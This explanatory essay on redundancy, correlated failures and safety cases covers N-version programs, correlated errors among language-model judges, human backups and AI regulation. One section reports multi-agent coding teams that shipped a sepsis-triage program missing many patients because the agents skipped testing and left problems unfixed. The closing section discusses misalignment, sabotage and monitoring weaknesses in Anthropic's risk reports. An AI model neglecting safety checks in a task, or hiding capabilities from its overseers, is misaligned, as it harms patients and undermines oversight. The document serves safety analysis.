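Suppose a machine has two channels, each able to do the job alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

where p is each channel's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a common cause. That is about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times worse. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a third channel with the same weakness would lower the total by less than 1 percent. Halving β would nearly halve it.

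Multiplying the failure rates of two separately tested channels gives their joint failure rate only if the channels fail independently, which separate tests can't check. Testing the channels together avoids this assumption but takes far more tests. About 3,000 demands without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that one channel fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Showing directly that both fail together less than once in a million demands takes about 3 million demands without a joint failure.

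### Programs that failed together

*N-version programming* applies redundancy to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs or follows the majority. Swedish railways used two programs for signals near Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9 percent of these tests, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on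 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be zero as well as 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup for the second against this fault. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

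Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They collected 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, from 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

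Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one program had failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Most of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would allow. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the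 largest permitted input, where a backup would be most useful.

### Language models that share wrong answers

Comparing two models' answers doesn't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

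An alarm that compares two models' answers would therefore miss most of the cases on the first leaderboard where both models are wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from unusually plausible wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, nine such judges are worth

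9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, about 2.5 times the rate that the pairwise correlations predict. No vote or other way of choosing among these models' answers could have solved those 17 problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

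For two models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of accuracy and correlation. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 models, partly by training probes to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models:

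| Error rate of each model | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, ρ = 0.26 | Both wrong, ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 14.5% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.026% | 0.036% |

If the error rates stay the same, choosing a backup from another family lowers joint errors by about an eighth in the top row and by just over a quarter in the bottom row. The measured benefit, however, was small and inconsistent. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9 percent of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 percent when they came from the same family. With another kind of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

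The bottom row matters most for safety. When failures are rare, even a modest correlation makes joint failures hundreds of times more common than they would be if failures were independent. The correlations come from models with much higher error rates, so engineers would have to measure ρ again for a system that rarely fails.

Measuring shared errors usually requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial check that doesn't. An engineer can ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two answers can't both be true. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently get the comparison backwards.

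A checking model can also pick up an error directly if it reads the first model's reasoning and accepts it.

### Choosing a backup that fails differently

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for common-cause failures among components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The same factors apply to models. Two models with the same task and training data can learn the same shortcut, such as relying on the hospital's tag, and two models that read the same sensor receive the same bad input. A radiologist would ignore the tag but could still be misled by the same blurred film as the models.

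Superficial changes do little to make programs fail differently. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. Changing the programming language had a moderate effect, and changing the model had the largest.

Using a different sensor for the backup can remove a cause of failure that the two models would otherwise share. When the taxiing aircraft's camera lens is dirty, GPS can still give a position, but the monitor that looks for the painted centre line can't, because it also uses the camera images.

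A backup can also apply a physical rule or do a different task. In the Tempe crash, the changing labels would not have affected a backup that only measured the distance to anything solid ahead and braked when the gap became too short. But it would still depend on its distance sensor, and it might brake for harmless objects.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, argue that designers of driverless cars should choose redundancy by asking which functions must survive each fault. Counting sensors doesn't answer this, because each type can replace only part of what another does. Cameras are good at recognizing objects, lasers at measuring distance and radar at measuring speed.

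An invented car with 18 components illustrates the method. It kept enough of every function overall, but failed the check when each direction was assessed separately. The largest gap was in estimating the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radar had failed. The car passed when it only had to reach a safe stop after a camera, laser or radar failure, instead of continuing to drive in a reduced mode.

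The principle is sound, but the performance figures are assumptions. The formula for combining sensors leaves out shared causes of failure, which Ferreira and Fallahi say engineers must model separately. Fog weakens both cameras and lasers, so adding up their separate contributions could make the car look safer than it is. The cost model also leaves out the towing and lost trips that more frequent stops would cause.

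### A person as the backup

People usually make different mistakes from models, but they need time to take over. At 20 m/s, the car in the earlier braking example stops after 63 metres if its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and after 153 metres if the driver takes 6. Both reaction times are illustrative. In Tempe, even an immediate warning would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver looking at a phone.

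A person can therefore catch sudden errors only by watching all the time; otherwise, the machine has to stay safe until the person is ready to take over. Ferreira and Fallahi describe the same division in car standards. With ordinary driver assistance, the driver is the final fallback. At Level 4, where the car drives itself under specified conditions, it must manage its own fallback without relying on an immediate human response.

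It is hard to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right, and an operator who relies on it too much can stop being an independent check. Suppose a classifier and a radiologist each misread 10 percent of films, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 films, both are wrong on about 10. Now suppose the radiologist accepts the classifier's answer on a random half of the films without looking at them. The radiologist's error rate is still 10 percent, but both are now wrong on about 55 films, 50 from the half accepted without looking and 5 from the rest.

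The radiologist's accuracy alone would not reveal this change. A hospital could detect it by including test films that the classifier is known to misread and counting how many of those errors the radiologist catches. It could also ask for the radiologist's reading before showing the classifier's answer, though this saves less time.

People who help from a distance may also lack the information they need. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated position for the cup, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. An operator who sees only that the gripper has closed might not even notice the failure. If the operator's only view comes from a camera that the robot also relies on, a fault in that camera can cause both to fail.

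One operator can often look after many machines, but only if the machines need help at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average 10 cars need help at once, and more than 20 do so only about 0.2 percent of the time, so 20 operators would nearly always be enough. But if a single event, such as a power cut, makes a third of the cars ask for help at once, more than 300 of them have to wait. A company should therefore consider shared events as well as average demand when it decides how many operators it needs and what the cars do while they wait.

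### When nobody checks the whole

Adding checkers can make each one less likely to act. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have studied it among bystanders in emergencies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it among AI agents.

In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The two goals conflicted, so the agents had to choose between them. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

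With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

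Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the finished program on real data, found that it was missing patients, or tried to fix the problem once they had found it. The table shows how much better each arrangement did than an ordinary team, averaged over the models, and how much of the gain remained after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours:

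| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain left after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document barely changed how often agents tested the program, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made their decisions more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. The group chat's average gain was not statistically significant.

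The adjustment can't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

The gap on the sepsis task remained when agents reviewed each other's work, even when their prompts told them to look for safety problems. It also remained when every coding agent was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Hospitals may face a similar problem if they ask both a nurse and a radiologist to check a classifier, because each may assume that the other has looked. The hospital should therefore name one person who must check the final result and can stop its use.

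## Building the safety argument from both kinds of evidence

A person with the power to stop a system's use also needs good reasons for letting it run. A safety case sets out those reasons so that other people can check them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The smallest claims rest directly on evidence and together support larger ones, up to the top claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

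For the knee classifier, the top claim might be that it will lead to a needless operation for fewer than one patient in 10,000 at a particular clinic. One smaller claim would be that its diagnoses don't depend on the hospital's tag. The engineer could support this with the classifier's answers on several hundred films with the tag removed. Another smaller claim would be that radiologists catch most of the classifier's mistakes. The hospital could support this with the radiologists' results on test films that the classifier misreads. Both claims also need the assumption that later films and radiologists will be like those in the tests.

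Assumptions can stop being true after approval, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking some of the argument's smaller claims while the system is in use. If the top claim is that a driverless car won't hit pedestrians, a smaller one might be that it stays at least a metre away from them. Engineers can count how often cars come closer than that. A high count suggests that something is wrong with the car or the argument, and ideally engineers find the problem before anyone gets hurt.

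### Taking out a breathing tube

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back in an emergency, while removing it late raises the patient's risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the prediction be "timely".

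The researchers chose a convolutional network because its AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. The gap is large, but the alternatives may have been poorly tuned. A random forest scored only 0.748, and it is unusual for a forest to score well below a single tree. The researchers also did not try an additive model such as an explainable boosting machine, so the study doesn't establish that the task needs an uninterpretable network.

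The researchers used influential examples to decide which patients to include in the training data. Some patients had needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours after its removal, and the researchers suspected that these failed removals would teach the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network without these patients and one with them, and their overall accuracy barely differed. They then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed removals correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it. Using influence functions, which estimate each training example's effect on a prediction, the researchers found three failed removals among the 15 most harmful examples for this patient.

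The researchers excluded the failed removals, but one patient is weak evidence for that decision. Counting how often each network was right across all the disagreements would have been a more direct test. They could also have kept the patients whose removals failed and labelled them "not ready".

The researchers used feature relevance to check whether the network relied on sensible factors. They applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares an input with a reference, and averaged the scores over the dataset. The patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures scored highest. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking was consistent with the medical literature and the opinions of the clinicians they consulted. The reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, and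 a different reference might have produced a different ranking.

The researchers used counterfactuals to test robustness. The network scored one 78-year-old patient at 0.93, where any score above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The researchers searched for altered versions of this patient that the network would score as ready to come off the ventilator. They found three, which changed five, nine and five of the 25 features. They took the minimum of five as a sign of robustness for this patient but said that they would need to examine many more. The search may also have missed a smaller change.

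All three versions include a lower pressure setting, a different ventilator mode and a successful trial of breathing without help. Doctors make or order these changes, often because they already think the patient is nearly ready. The network's predictions may therefore partly reflect the doctors' judgement, much as the pneumonia models' predictions reflected the effects of intensive care. Its explanations would look medically sensible either way. Retraining without these features would show how much of the 0.923 depends on them.

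Jia and colleagues arranged their evidence in a diagram that marks unfinished parts of the argument:

| Claim | Evidence | What they left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this argument | The whole claim |
| The choice of model weighs performance against readability | AUC of six models | Nothing |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential examples | Other training choices, such as settings |
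| The software is correctly built | None in this argument | The whole claim |
| The model performs well | AUC of six models | Nothing |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Tests on more patients |
| Predictions rest on medically valid factors | Feature relevance, literature, clinicians | Nothing |

The performance claim needs more support than the diagram suggests. AUC doesn't show how often the network would recommend removing a tube too early, because that depends on the threshold. The argument also contains no monitor or fallback. An obvious fallback is to leave the tube in until a doctor has examined the patient, but this carries the risks of late removal.

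The researchers concluded that explanations were valuable but not sufficient. There was no agreed way to tell a good explanation method from a bad one, and two published evaluations had produced different results for plain gradients. A clinician still has to judge whether what an explanation shows is right. The researchers expected that a hospital would often also need clinical trials before using such a network.

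### Adding up the remaining risk

A safety case that includes containment can estimate how many errors get past every safeguard. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 percent of cases, its monitor misses 20 percent of those errors, and the fallback fails in 5 percent of the cases that the monitor catches. The remaining failure rate is

0.01 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.0024

or 0.24 percent. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors. The monitor misses 20 and catches 80, and the fallback fails on 4 of the 80, so 24 errors get through.

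Most of these 24 are errors the monitor missed. A perfect fallback would only reduce the total to 20, while a monitor that missed half as many errors would reduce it to 14.5.

Improving the model may help less than the formula implies. If engineers halve the error rate, the formula gives 0.12 percent, but only if the monitor still misses 20 percent of the remaining errors. If the monitor would have caught all 50 of the errors they remove, it misses 20 of the remaining 50, the fallback fails on 1.5 of the other 30, and the rate falls only to 0.215 percent. The safeguards may also share weaknesses, so engineers have to measure the monitor on the model's actual errors and the fallback on the cases that reach it.

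The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 9,900 correct cases, the fallback takes over another 495 times. If the fallback fails in 5 percent of these cases too, it adds about 25 failures and doubles the total.

### What trials can show

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent. That takes about 3/p trials without a failure, or 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

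These trials must also resemble real use and be independent of each other. Successive pictures from a car's camera are too alike to count as independent trials. After retraining, the old trials count only if engineers can justify treating the new model like the old one.

Engineers can estimate some terms in the residual-risk calculation more precisely than others. With 100 errors in 10,000 labelled cases, they know that the model's error rate is roughly between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. They can test the monitor on only those 100 errors, so its miss rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 29 percent. With four failures in 80 cases, the fallback's failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percent. Engineers can learn more about the fallback by triggering it on purpose. The monitor is harder to test, because errors that engineers plant may be easier to catch than real ones.

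Testing alone can't support the strictest safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby put the limit for catastrophic failures of airliners at about one per billion flight hours, and one aircraft would take about 115,000 years to fly that long. Aircraft makers instead rely on a thorough understanding of the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect about 10n more. Without that prior confidence, there is only a 50 percent chance of another n hours without a failure.

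Explanations of neural networks do not give this kind of confidence. A model with a 1 percent error rate has faults, and a list of important features doesn't put an upper limit on how often those faults cause errors. Explanation can replace trials when it covers a whole component, as in an exhaustive comparison of two short decision trees. A proof can also replace trials for a simple braking controller, given stated assumptions about the road and the brakes.

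For a large network, explanation helps mainly by showing which trials are relevant. Testing the classifier on thirty thousand films from the hospital with the tag gives little evidence about how it will perform at a hospital without one. An engineer who knows about the tag can collect films without it, but still needs to run the classifier on them to find out how often it is wrong.

### Trusting the model or guarding it

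Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to assurance. In the first, engineers try to make the learned component itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. In the second, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers trust the component as little as possible and guard it with simpler parts that they can fully check.

Guarding works best when conventional instruments can detect the danger. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can detect when the aircraft is about to leave and turn it back. The safety case can then be made without any claim about what the network has learned. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of letting it share a road.

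An ordinary road is harder, because conventional methods don't recognize pedestrians well enough. A simple guard can brake for anything solid ahead, but frontal collisions are only one danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A guard designed to cover more of these would probably also brake needlessly more often. This is the strongest argument for improving the model itself, since better perception can prevent many kinds of accident, detect danger earlier and avoid abrupt stops.

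Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most real systems will combine the two approaches. One of their designs borrows from nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits and a third shuts it down. In a car, a learned system would drive, a second learned system with its own perception would watch for trouble, and a conventional emergency brake would act last. The second system only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. That claim is modest enough for testing to support, and nobody has to prove that the second system is safe. The main safety claim still depends on whether the brake covers enough of the dangers.

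### Guarding a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model is harder to guard because its developers can't list in advance everything people will use it for. Some of its outputs are easy to check, however the model arrived at them. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a simulator can test an aircraft design. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a simulator might not be able to handle an aircraft whose left and right sides differ.

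Medical advice and business strategy have no such checker. A second model can review the answer, but it may share the first model's mistakes or lack the context it needs. For example, if a user asks for help rewriting a text, the second model may be unable to distinguish someone improving their own English from someone disguising a copied essay. Safeguards inside the first model are even weaker as independent evidence, because they rely on the same interpretation of the situation as the answer they are supposed to check.

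Designers can still limit what the model can do. For example, software can block large payments without determining why an agent tried to make them. Designers can also restrict what the model is used for. A medical-advice service doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, and people can list the dangers of a narrower service. Neither measure helps a patient who believes a wrong answer about a drug. For that harm, the safety case has to rely on the model's error rate and on a person competent to check the advice.

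Models keep improving, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that serious failures will decline as quickly as minor ones. They cite Philip Koopman's example of two systems. One has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly every fault in the first system and about 1 percent of those in the second. Fixing the faults they have seen would almost eliminate failures in the first system, but the second would still fail about 99 percent as often.

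Nobody knows how closely any particular language model resembles the second system. Bloomfield and Rushby base their pessimism partly on the doubtful view that language models have no model of the world. Koopman's example does not depend on that view, and it gives developers a reason to keep external guards even after a model's failures become rare.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of evidence for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for organizations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and includes backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. Neither article prescribes an explanation method or a maximum error rate.

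Under the original Act, these articles would apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

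The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own rules. For cars, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and calls for an assurance argument for the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before agreement on a full standard.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation covers systems that assist people or work with them. It calls for explainability and also addresses how to reduce the risk that remains when a model can't be explained well enough. For unmanned aircraft, the industry standard F3269-17 endorses guarding complex functions with conventional software that checks them in flight.

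Medical regulators ask for evidence that the software works correctly and that its output is meaningful for patients. Jia and colleagues think explanations can help only with the second kind of evidence. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on planned changes, manufacturers can get approval in advance for specified updates to a model. Jia and colleagues advise producing new explanations after every update, so manufacturers should include this step in their plans for these updates and state what happens if the new explanations differ from the old ones.

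### A safety argument for Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a similar structure to general-purpose models. Part of it argues, through eight main claims, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic is less confident in its claims about containment, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist.

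The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. A residual-risk calculation that included this classifier would have been wrong for those months, even with a carefully measured miss rate, because it assumed that the classifier was running.

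Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

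The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review therefore gives some independent support to the top claim but much less to the argument for it. This matters because a safety case should let readers reach the conclusion from the evidence it presents, and the reviewers reached it mostly on other grounds.

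Limited capability is also a reason that may no longer hold for the next model. METR already relied partly on it a year earlier, when it agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

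Evidence on AI that speeds up AI research suggests that this reason is getting weaker. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).
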